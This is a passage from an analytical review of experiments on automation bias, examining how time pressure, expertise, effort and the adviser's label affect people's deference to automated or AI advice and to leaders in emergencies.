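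Skitka calls this an action bias, but it may have been good judgement, at least in the reactor scenario. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, gauges that are right 90% of the time show none, and their errors are independent. If the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand, it is still 31% after both readings. Cutting off some people's electricity for a few hours is reasonable if it avoids a 31% chance of a radioactive release. Real faults are much rarer than the 50% assumed here, so a real operator would need more evidence, but the students had no figure for how rare faults were.

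The students had no supervisor to ring and had to give an answer, so the scenarios left out the conditions in which people wait. Their preference for action therefore doesn't show that people in emergencies act without waiting.

### Unsure people and a random adviser

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used higher imagined stakes. In the first experiment, 135 participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then identified targets for simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, some marked as enemy sites and others as civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them. They could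 then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

The robot's advice was random. Participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time when it disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. The robot's presence in the room made no difference. In a second experiment, with 423 participants and virtual robots, participants again changed most of their answers after a disagreement, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

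The images went by quickly, but participants had unlimited time to decide. They got no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. The robot described itself as fallible but programmed to process imagery. A participant who reasonably believed it was right 80% of the time should have followed it when unsure.

The participants were somewhat selective. They rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100 when they later changed it, and at 66 when they kept it. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not a disagreement followed, the published figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. This still did a lot of damage, because more of their first answers were right than wrong.

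The experiment is therefore strong evidence that unsure people will defer to a machine on a grave question, but weaker evidence of automation bias. Participants could not look at the marked image again, so their only evidence against the machine's advice was a memory they did not trust. Someone who doubts that automation bias is strong would expect much the same result.

### Experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

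*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by radiologists' experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these gaps combine the harm from bad advice with any help from good advice. Nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading cases without a suggestion. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. If their own readings are worse, it makes sense for them to defer more, but this leaves them less protected when the system fails.

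*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only nine readers, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could make a large difference, but the pattern agrees with the mammography experiment.

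### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

People who follow bad advice from a computer may be just as likely to follow it from another source. To test this, researchers give people the same wrong answer and change only its stated source.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was real or computer-generated. Every face came with a prediction, labelled as AI for some participants and as human for others, and half of the predictions were wrong. Participants agreed with an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions when these were labelled as AI and 16.7 when they were labelled as human. Across all 80 predictions, agreement did not differ significantly between the two labels.

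Most of that agreement probably wasn't deference. In an earlier study, people without advice were right about 67% of the time. At that rate, they would have made the same mistake as the AI on about 13 of its 40 wrong predictions even without advice, so wrong advice misled them on only about five more faces. Correct advice helped them on about four, and their overall accuracy, 66%, was almost the same as without advice. The paper's table of faces suggests that unaided accuracy on these faces was nearer 72%. If so, wrong advice misled people on about seven faces and correct advice helped on only about two.

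People also seem to mislead doctors as easily as machines do. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether it was labeled as coming from AI or from a human expert.

The label did matter to Greek schoolteachers, but only when the score they saw was too low. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave more than 1,300 teachers a piece of student work with a score of five out of ten. Some teachers got work that deserved an eight, and others got work that deserved a two. A checklist showed which parts of the answer were right, so they could easily work out the correct mark. When the five was too low, teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was attributed to AI instead of a colleague. When it was too high, the label made no significant difference.

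The 22% is relative. If teachers correcting a colleague ended up one point away from the right mark on average, those correcting the AI would have been 1.22 points away. A lack of opportunity to check is unlikely to explain the difference, because all the teachers had the checklist. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who accepted harsh AI scores tended to credit the AI with ability and responsibility, as if strictness were a sign of competence. But the study randomly assigned only the labels, not the teachers' opinions, so those opinions may partly have been justifications for the marks.

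*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers described AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and that most did not want to use it. The extra deference to AI was greatest among younger, better-educated and more technically confident teachers. People's general opinions of machines are therefore a poor guide to how they will respond to a particular recommendation. Pearson's participants also described their own behaviour inaccurately. Those who said they had always used the predictions agreed with only about 50 of the 80.

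### Effort, rewards and attitudes

Disagreeing with a machine often takes more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work affects people's judgments, in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. When workers thought an answer was wrong, half of them only had to mark it as wrong, while the rest also had to enter the correct figure. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment in their international review of AI safety.

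Participants who had to enter a figure rejected fewer answers and let more errors through, as the effort theory predicts. The effect was small. They also rejected fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy was no worse.

A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people miss errors because they don't bother to check, since the bonus was 75 pence and only the top tenth would get it. Many workers may also have lacked the knowledge to recognize some errors, in which case more effort or time would not have helped much. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted.

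Beck and colleagues also made the AI's first three answers either all correct or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how workers treated the next seven, although Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that a good record makes people check less. Three answers is a very short record, though, and workers who missed the early errors would have thought the record was good.

Workers with a favourable attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, missed more errors than sceptical workers. Pearson and colleagues likewise found that people with more positive attitudes were worse at telling real faces from generated ones when the advice came from AI. These findings are compatible with the Greek result, because sceptics can be better at catching errors than enthusiasts even if a group that is sceptical on the whole still defers more to AI than to a colleague.

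### Ignoring good advice

An experiment that counts only responses to wrong advice will make people look too trusting. Suppose a panel is right 95% of the time and an operator 70% of the time, with independent errors and only two possible answers. In 100 cases, they will disagree 32 times on average, and the panel will be right in 28.5 of those. If the operator follows the panel in 60% of disagreements, they will accept about two wrong recommendations and reject more than eleven correct ones. The experiment would record a 60% rate of commission errors, although the operator's main problem is that they follow the panel too rarely.

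In some experiments, people give automated advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions, and that having the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found the same underweighting among people checking facts online, and attributed it more to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI. But participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. People can therefore check less because a machine is there and still give its advice too little weight.

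Physicians may also have neglected good advice in a trial led by Goh, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without access and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not measure which of these happened.

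### How often the machine fails

The aid in Skitka's flight task failed about once every five and a half minutes. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases after the warm-up, and half of the predictions about faces were wrong. Researchers need frequent failures to get results in a short session, but a tunnel operator might go years without seeing the fire panel indicate the wrong end of the tunnel.

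Because the machines in these experiments fail often, each experiment is a poor guide to the total harm from deference. People with a better machine have fewer wrong recommendations to follow. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women to different kinds of breast screening. Radiologists working with an AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by radiologists without AI. The extra cancers the AI helped them find outnumbered any they missed by relying on it.

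But if people check automated advice less the longer it has been reliable, students who see a failure every few minutes should be more alert than an operator who has never seen one. Laboratory experiments would then underestimate how often the operator would follow the panel when it indicates the wrong end of the tunnel. The operator also has a reason to be careful that the students lacked, because there are people in the cars. An hour-long simulation can't show which difference matters more.

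## Experiments that shorten the time to decide

In most experiments that give people the same task and the same aid but different amounts of time, those with less time follow the aid more. They do so partly because their own judgement gets worse, and following the aid more seems to do little harm unless the aid is poor.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time depended on the aid more. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

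Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose a hurried tunnel operator is right 70% of the time about which end of the tunnel the fire is at, and the operator and the panel make independent errors. Suppose also that haste makes the operator follow the panel in 70% of their disagreements instead of 40%. If the panel is right 95% of the time, following it more often raises the operator's final accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. If the panel is right only 60% of the time, following it more often lowers the operator's final accuracy from 66% to 63%.

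In earlier work by Rice and Keller, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and matched or beat the aid's own performance. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* suggests time pressure as a possible way to overcome people's reluctance to use good automation. This would be risky, because operators would also follow the aid more closely if it stopped working properly.

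The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an experiment that varied both the time pressure and the difficulty of the search. Complying with the aid under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. People who can see the target for themselves have less to gain from an aid.

### When hurried people do not defer more

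*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no sign that time pressure made people rely more on an automated aid. The researchers asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds for each bag. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they searched. For half of the bags, participants had an aid that was right 85% of the time.

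Participants with ten seconds were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those with five. The aid did not reduce this difference, and participants were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). They also stopped searching harmless bags sooner when they had the aid, but this effect was no stronger under the five-second limit.

Participants with five seconds to decide would probably have done better by deferring more to the aid. On a standard measure of how well dangerous bags are told from harmless ones, the aid scored 2.59. Participants scored 1.96 with five seconds and 2.81 with ten, averaged over bags screened with and without the aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest that it made sense for participants not to depend on the aid too much, because they were more accurate without it. That is true of the participants with ten seconds, but doubtful for those with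 five.

The participants may not have known this. The researchers told them that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but not how often. In every 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, and a participant who keeps finding nothing in bags marked as dangerous may easily underrate the aid. The experiment could also have missed a modest increase in dependence, because it compared two groups of only about 22 people each.

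### More disagreements with the aid

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online participants judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer, with no time limit on either of their answers. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the participants knew this figure.

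Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the system, but they also note that hurried participants had more chances to change. The published averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. Because the system was usually right, people who made more mistakes disagreed with it more often.

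Assuming that participants' first answers were equally accurate whether the system was right or wrong, they disagreed with it on about 35% of pairs after a ten-second look and 39% after a two-second look. This means they changed their answer in about 42% of disagreements after the longer look and 45% after the shorter one. By this rough calculation, more than half of the apparent increase in reliance came from the extra disagreements. The rest came from a slightly greater tendency to switch when they disagreed.

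Participants deferred too little at every speed. They would have been right on 92.3% of pairs if they had always copied the system, but their final answers were right on only 79.8% after ten seconds and 77.6% after two. The system's advice still reduced the accuracy they lost by rushing from about five percentage points to about two.

It is less clear whether haste makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. On the pairs that the system got wrong, its advice reduced participants' accuracy, relative to their first answers, by 31% after a ten-second look and by 44% after a two-second look. This difference was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two wrong recommendations at each speed, which is too few to rule out a real increase.

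Whether participants switched to the system's answer seems to have depended more on their own doubts than on the quality of the advice. When they had described their first answer as a guess, they switched on 30% of the pairs the system got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. When they had been definite, both figures were about 7%. They had little else to judge by, because the photographs disappeared before the advice appeared. Many of these errors would not count as automation bias under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, since participants could no longer check the evidence.

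Hua and colleagues had run a similar experiment earlier with an easier set of faces. The results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant, possibly because participants did so well unaided that the system could do little to help.

### Advice before or after a first answer

People who see advice before forming a view may respond to time pressure differently from people who see it afterwards. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using a puzzle about sick aliens. Participants applied a list of rules to an alien's symptoms to choose one of several medicines. They scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for any other that worked. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, one worth half a point 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the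 time, so it averaged 0.7 points.

The main experiment had 316 participants, who each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half had a timer that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. The pressure was mild, since participants could carry on after the timer reached zero and turned red. When the AI's recommendation was flawed, participants who saw it at the start of each puzzle gave the same answer as the AI 59% of the time with the timer and 41% without it. Among participants who first had to give their own answer, the figures were 44% and 36%.

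The increase from 41% to 59% probably overstates the rise in deference. Hurried people may settle on the first medicine that works, which will sometimes happen to be the second-best one that the AI recommended. Haste does seem to have made people's own choices worse, since the scores of those with no AI fell from 66% without the timer to 51% with it.

Following flawed advice more often did the hurried participants little harm. Those who saw the recommendation first scored 74% with the timer and 77% without it, a drop of three percentage points. People with no AI dropped about 15, though that figure is rough because the group was small. The timer also cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. At those rates, a hurried participant would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes and an unhurried one about 12. Making hurried people answer before they saw the advice raised their average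 score by only two percentage points and added 14 seconds to each puzzle. In a fire, those seconds could easily matter more than the small gain in accuracy.

The average combines two groups that responded differently. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they followed flawed recommendations, and a participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the next ten. Among hurried participants in the group that followed the AI more, answering before seeing the advice raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. It mostly just slowed the others down. The analysis was exploratory, so a repeat study may not find a gain of the same size. None of the personality questionnaires significantly predicted who would follow the AI too much.

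A short time limit can also stop people from taking advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. Cutting the time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less, while cutting the study time had no consistent effect on their reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, cites work in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's.

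These results agree fairly well with Kruglanski's theory that hurried people seize on an early answer and then freeze on it. Haste makes people follow advice more when it comes first, but keep their own answer when they already have one and little time to revise it. The results don't show that a desire for certainty causes this, because people also need time to read a recommendation and compare it with their own answer. The face-matching experiment fits either explanation. It limited how long people could look but not how long they could reconsider, and they changed their answers slightly more when they had less time to look.

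### How often and how strongly people defer

When the answer is a number, people can accept part of the advice, and the weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and an AI says 60%. If the pathologist settles on 45%, the weight of advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25. A final estimate of 30% gives −0.5, because the pathologist has moved away from the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is zero.

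People can defer more strongly without deferring more often. Suppose 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the pathologist's first estimate is also 30%, and the AI's estimate is 10%. The laboratory can run a certain genetic test only if at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. A final estimate of 24% has a weight of advice of 0.3, meaning that the pathologist moved three-tenths of the way to the AI's estimate. A final estimate of 12% has a weight of 0.9. Both wrongly rule out the test, so a researcher who counts overturned judgements will count one in each case, even though the pathologist's error is six percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second.

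In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI system. About half of the predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the others.

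Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct alone became incorrect after wrong advice. Of these cases, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the experts gave way more often than that when wrong advice contradicted them. In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong judgement.

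Deference did become stronger. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, and its average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In the 19 overturned judgements in each condition, the average error was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, however, the gap in severity could easily be due to chance.

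The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 is statistically significant, but the experts may not have been wrong to give the advice more weight. When two estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, the best weight for the advice is the person's squared error divided by the sum of the person's and the adviser's squared errors. Equally good estimates should therefore each get half the weight. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the AI was about as accurate as an unhurried expert, the best weight on its advice would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56, almost exactly the change that Rosbach and colleagues observed.

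Their measure also counts changes that have nothing to do with advice. The experts made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and they may judge the same image differently on another day. If an expert says 40% in the first round and 50% in the second, and the AI says 60%, the measure records a weight of 0.5 even if the expert ignored the AI. It also disregards direction, so a move from 40% to 30%, away from the same advice, counts as 0.25 instead of −0.5. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so some of the increase may be noise. A fairer test would have the experts judge the images twice without advice, to show how much their estimates change on their own.

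Overall, the AI helped. When experts used it, their average error was 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and 12.2 with the countdown. Time pressure therefore raised their error by about half a point, compared with 1.7 points when they worked without the AI, but the difference between these two increases was not statistically significant. More experienced experts moved less towards the AI's answers, which helped them when the AI was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

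### Why the results differ

The figures below from Swaroop and colleagues are for participants who saw the recommendation first. In their smaller experiment, each participant worked both with and without the timer.

| Experiment | Task and participants | Time allowed | Quality of the aid | Following the aid when hurried | Loss from haste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rieger and colleagues | Luggage screening, 45 novices | 5 or 10 seconds | Right on 85% of bags | No detectable change | 6.7 points, much the same with or without the aid |
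| Hua and colleagues | Face matching, 129 online participants | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | Right on 92.3% of pairs | Changed answer on 17.7% of pairs, up from 14.8% | About 5 points before advice, 2 after |
| Swaroop and colleagues, smaller experiment | Medicine puzzles, 159 online participants | 60-second timer or none | Average score of 70% | Matched 56% of flawed advice, up from 51% (not significant) | None without the AI, 2 points with it |
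| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | Medicine puzzles, 316 online participants | 60-second timer or none | Average score of 70% | Matched 59% of flawed advice, up from 41% | 15 points without the AI, 3 with it |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour-cell estimates, 28 experts | 10 seconds or no limit | About half of predictions highly accurate | Weight of 0.54, up from 0.48 | 1.7 points without the AI, 0.5 with it |

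The severity of the time limit may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Rieger and colleagues point out that the drone experiments used much stronger time pressure than theirs, and may have forced people to depend on the aid. Limits can be compared by dividing the time people take when unhurried by the time allowed, much as in the workload model that Staal describes. People usually take five or six seconds to match two faces, so a two-second limit gives a ratio of nearly three. The ratio was about 1.3 both for the puzzles and for harmless bags in the luggage task, but only the puzzle-solvers followed the aid more.

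Some of the remaining difference may come from how easily participants could check the machine's answer. Hurried participants in the luggage task took about two and a half seconds to find a weapon, so they could often confirm an alarm within the five seconds. Working through the alien's symptoms took most of a minute. Accepting the AI's answer saved nearly all of that work, which gives people a reason to defer as soon as they feel rushed. The luggage aid saved less work because participants could search quickly and well without it.

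Researchers also use "reliance" to describe different measurements. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions. Participants used the automation more often when time was short, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. Someone may ask for a machine's help more often and still judge its answers as critically as before. Hua and colleagues cite a medical experiment as evidence of greater reliance because people with an aid searched X-rays less when hurried. But people also search less under a short limit without relying more on an aid, as participants in the luggage experiment did on harmless bags. Less searching shows greater reliance only if hurrying reduces people's searching more when they have the aid than when they don't.

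Researchers also summarise each other's work inconsistently. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 luggage-screening paper by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Hua and colleagues describe luggage-screening research as showing that people rely on it more. The luggage experiment that Rieger and Manzey ran with Heilmann supports neither description, so it would be unwise to base any general claim about time pressure on this task.

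Asking people for a first answer lets researchers distinguish deference from agreement, but it also gives people a position to defend, which may reduce deference. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by recording first answers in a separate session, but the two-week delay added noise.

Testing the same people with and without a time limit creates another difficulty. In the smaller of their two experiments, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 participants alternate between five-minute periods with and without a timer. People who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. This made the two conditions more alike, which probably helps explain why the increase in following flawed advice was so small. It also suggests that time pressure can still affect how people work after it ends, at least for a few minutes.

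The participants in these tasks had no one to wait for. In the luggage experiment, letting the time run out counted as declaring the bag safe, and one participant apparently normally cleared bags this way. A tunnel operator who lets a minute pass may instead be hoping that the supervisor will ring back.

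## Experiments on leaders and groups under stress

The most direct laboratory test of centralisation of authority is an experiment by Driskell and Salas. Both seniors and juniors gave way to their partner more often when threatened. Experiments on waiting are mostly a separate literature, and few include a leader to wait for.

### A threat of tear gas

The subjects were 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student sat alone in a room and met his partner over what he thought was closed-circuit television. The partner was actually a recording of the same man for every student. Some students met him as Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and the others as Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

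In each of 25 trials, the pair judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. The student gave a first answer, saw his partner's and then made a final decision. The patterns were so alike that people in earlier tests had chosen each about half the time. The experimenters had arranged for the partner to disagree with the student's first answer in most trials.

The experimenters told half the students that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task, as in a drill they already knew and disliked. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents to match. The experimenters also told these students that only their own final score would count as the team's. No gas came, but these students reported feeling more panicky than the others.

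| Student's position | Kept own answer when calm | Kept own answer when threatened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner outranked him | 57.0% of disagreements | 41.1% |
| He outranked his partner | 73.3% | 59.5% |

The threat roughly halved the odds that a student would keep his own answer, whatever his rank. Driskell and Salas found no interaction between rank and stress (p = .79). With only about 20 students in each condition, they could have missed a modest difference in how the threat affected juniors and seniors. But if the threat had centralised authority, threatened seniors should have kept their own answers more often, and they kept them about 14 percentage points less often.

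Juniors deferred more than seniors in both conditions, so rank still mattered under threat. But threatened seniors deferred to a seaman in about 40% of disagreements, almost as often as calm juniors deferred to a lieutenant (43%). These results suggest that threat makes people defer more to anyone, not to leaders in particular. They can't show how widely this deference extends, because each student had only one adviser.

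A simpler explanation is that students worried about tear gas stopped caring about the checkerboard task. Someone who picks a final answer at random will keep his first answer half the time, so carelessness could explain why the seniors' figure fell towards 50%, but not why the juniors' figure fell well below it.

Driskell and Salas suggest two reasons for the extra deference. Stress may make people want more information when they have no objective way to check their judgement, or it may make them want to share responsibility for the result. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the threat of gas and the added responsibility always came together. It also didn't test the effect of haste, because the stressed students were under threat rather than time pressure.

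The experiment also can't show that deferring did any harm. Neither pattern was the better choice, so a student who switched was as likely to be right as one who didn't.

Two features of the set-up may have made leaders more receptive. First, the junior in a pair is the only other source of information, whereas the head of a large organisation can rely on a few trusted deputies and ignore everyone else. Driskell and Salas accept that authority may still centralise in larger groups. Second, the seaman on the recording gave his answer every time, but a real junior may stay silent.

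The students could do nothing about the gas, however well they judged the patterns, but a tunnel operator can end the danger by running the fans correctly. Driskell and Salas note that groups may respond differently to a threat they can remove.

### Leaders who have no solution

Hamblin's 1958 experiment shows that deference to a leader in a crisis can be conditional. Small groups played a game whose rules they had to work out. In some groups the rules then changed, so what they had learned no longer worked. Leaders gained influence in this crisis, but the groups tended to replace a leader who had no obvious solution to the new problem.

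This fits the condition Staw and colleagues put on their theory, that people rally behind a leader when they think they can win. It also suggests a danger specific to fast emergencies, which is that a group may not have time to discover that its leader has no answer. A tunnel crew with only one minute to act may follow its supervisor the whole time, even if it would have stopped doing so after five minutes.

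Expertise can also matter more than position. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes 40 teams facing a crisis, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member with no power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. Most groups reached the correct choice in discussion regardless of who had the most influence, so there was little sign of the rigidity that Staw and colleagues' theory predicts. The study compared competent experts with incompetent ones, not crisis with calm, so it shows that teams in a crisis can recognise expertise but not whether they do so better or worse than usual.

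Some of the older evidence for centralisation didn't measure whether people followed their leaders. Driskell and Salas cite Klein (1976), who simulated a panic and found that, under certain conditions, group members under stress held leaders more responsible. People can hold a leader responsible without having done what the leader wanted. Driskell and Salas also cite Worchel, Andreoli and Folger (1977), who found that members of competing groups named fewer people in their group as leaders than members of cooperating groups did. Competition is only loosely comparable to an emergency, and the number of leaders named doesn't show how often anyone obeyed them.

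In Torrance's research on military crews, rank affected group decisions even without a crisis. In the 1950s he gave bomber crews problems to solve together, and gunners who had the right answer failed to persuade their crews more often than pilots who had it. Studies of juniors who give way in emergencies therefore need a baseline for how often they give way in ordinary conditions.

Torrance's later work, like Lanzetta's study of four-person groups, suggests that leaders are receptive under stress. Lanzetta's groups also had more general discussion under stress, and he described their approach as more democratic. But foremen who played supervisors in an industrial simulation were more authoritarian with a crew that showed signs of stress than with one that didn't. These findings can both be true, because the crew was under stress in the simulation and the supervisor may have thought the crew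 needed firmer handling, whereas Driskell and Salas put the senior himself under threat.

Drucker (1970), in *The Effects of Threat-Induced Stress on Group Performance*, threatened only the leaders. He divided 120 army officers into 40 groups of three and had each group write a report on officer training. The next morning a lieutenant colonel summoned the leaders of half the groups. While they stood at attention, he told them their reports disgusted him and that he would write to their commanders to recommend discipline if they did no better. The leaders then went back to their groups to write two more reports.

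The reports from the threatened leaders' groups scored slightly higher than the others (an average of 20.3 against 17.1), but the difference was not statistically significant. Members of these groups who were not leaders rated the atmosphere lower, at about 64 out of 80 compared with 68 in the other groups. Drucker suggests that leaders may absorb a threat before it affects the group's work. The lower ratings also fit the prediction of Staw and colleagues that cohesion falls when the trouble seems to come from the group's own failings. But each report took up to an hour and a half, so the task hardly resembled an emergency. Drucker recorded the discussions but didn't analyse them, so there is no count of who deferred to whom.

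Stress can also make people think less about the group. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?*, found that people under stress took a narrower, more individual view of a team task, and that teams whose members did so performed worse. A member who stops thinking about the team may neither ask for advice nor offer any. *Tug-of-War*, a dissertation on power struggles in organisations, proposes that threatened people seek power to protect themselves if the team's structure encourages them to cope individually. If so, members of a team with individual rewards may compete for control in a crisis, which neither centralisation nor increased receptivity predicts.

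### Groups against the clock

Very few of these experiments limited time, but the second experiment in *Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure* put some discussion groups under time pressure and mapped who communicated with whom. In the hurried groups, participation was less equal and communication ran more through a few central members, whom the others saw as having the most influence over the decision.

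The experiment shows that haste can make a group without an appointed leader unequal. It did not test whether haste makes people obey a supervisor they already have. Part of the inequality may also come simply from having less time. Someone who opens by talking for two minutes uses a fifth of a ten-minute discussion but half of a four-minute one, which leaves the others less chance to catch up.

In *Effects of time pressure and task complexity*, Brown (1997) expected groups to centralise their communication on simple tasks and spread it out on complex ones, because those structures suited the tasks, and expected time pressure to strengthen both tendencies. The groups did centralise more on simple tasks, but time pressure did not strengthen the effect. The pressure was mild, however. Brown told the hurried groups that speed mattered as well as quality, and told the other groups only that quality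 mattered.

This leaves only thin evidence for a link between haste and centralisation. It also suggests that the difficulty of the problem may affect who talks to whom as much as the deadline does.

### When a directive leader helps

Whether a crew should simply do what its leader decides depends on what the leader knows. In experiments on groups working under time pressure, leaders were given either an accurate or an inaccurate solution in advance. Groups with authoritarian leaders produced the best estimates when the leader's solution was accurate and the worst when it was inaccurate, because a leader who directs a group passes on their own judgement almost unaltered. Groups with democratic leaders came in between, and it made little difference whether their leader had started with the right solution.

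Post, De Smet and colleagues (2022), in *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?*, tested the two leadership styles on simulated fires. They divided 216 students, two-thirds of them from a Belgian military academy, into 72 teams. In each team, one student played a fire commander, who led the team, and the others played a police officer and a chemical specialist. Each member held information the others lacked. For example, the chemical specialist could work out whether the next building would catch fire, and the police officer could work out whether to evacuate it. The team had up to ten minutes to decide where to send fire crews, which roads to close and whom to move.

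Half the teams had directive leaders, who gave instructions and expected the others to follow them, and half had participative leaders, who asked for ideas. The researchers picked as leader whoever in each team most preferred the assigned style, then coached that person with a list of prompts and a film clip. Each team handled two fires much like the ones it had practised on and two that differed from them, for example because there were too few crews to put out every fire.

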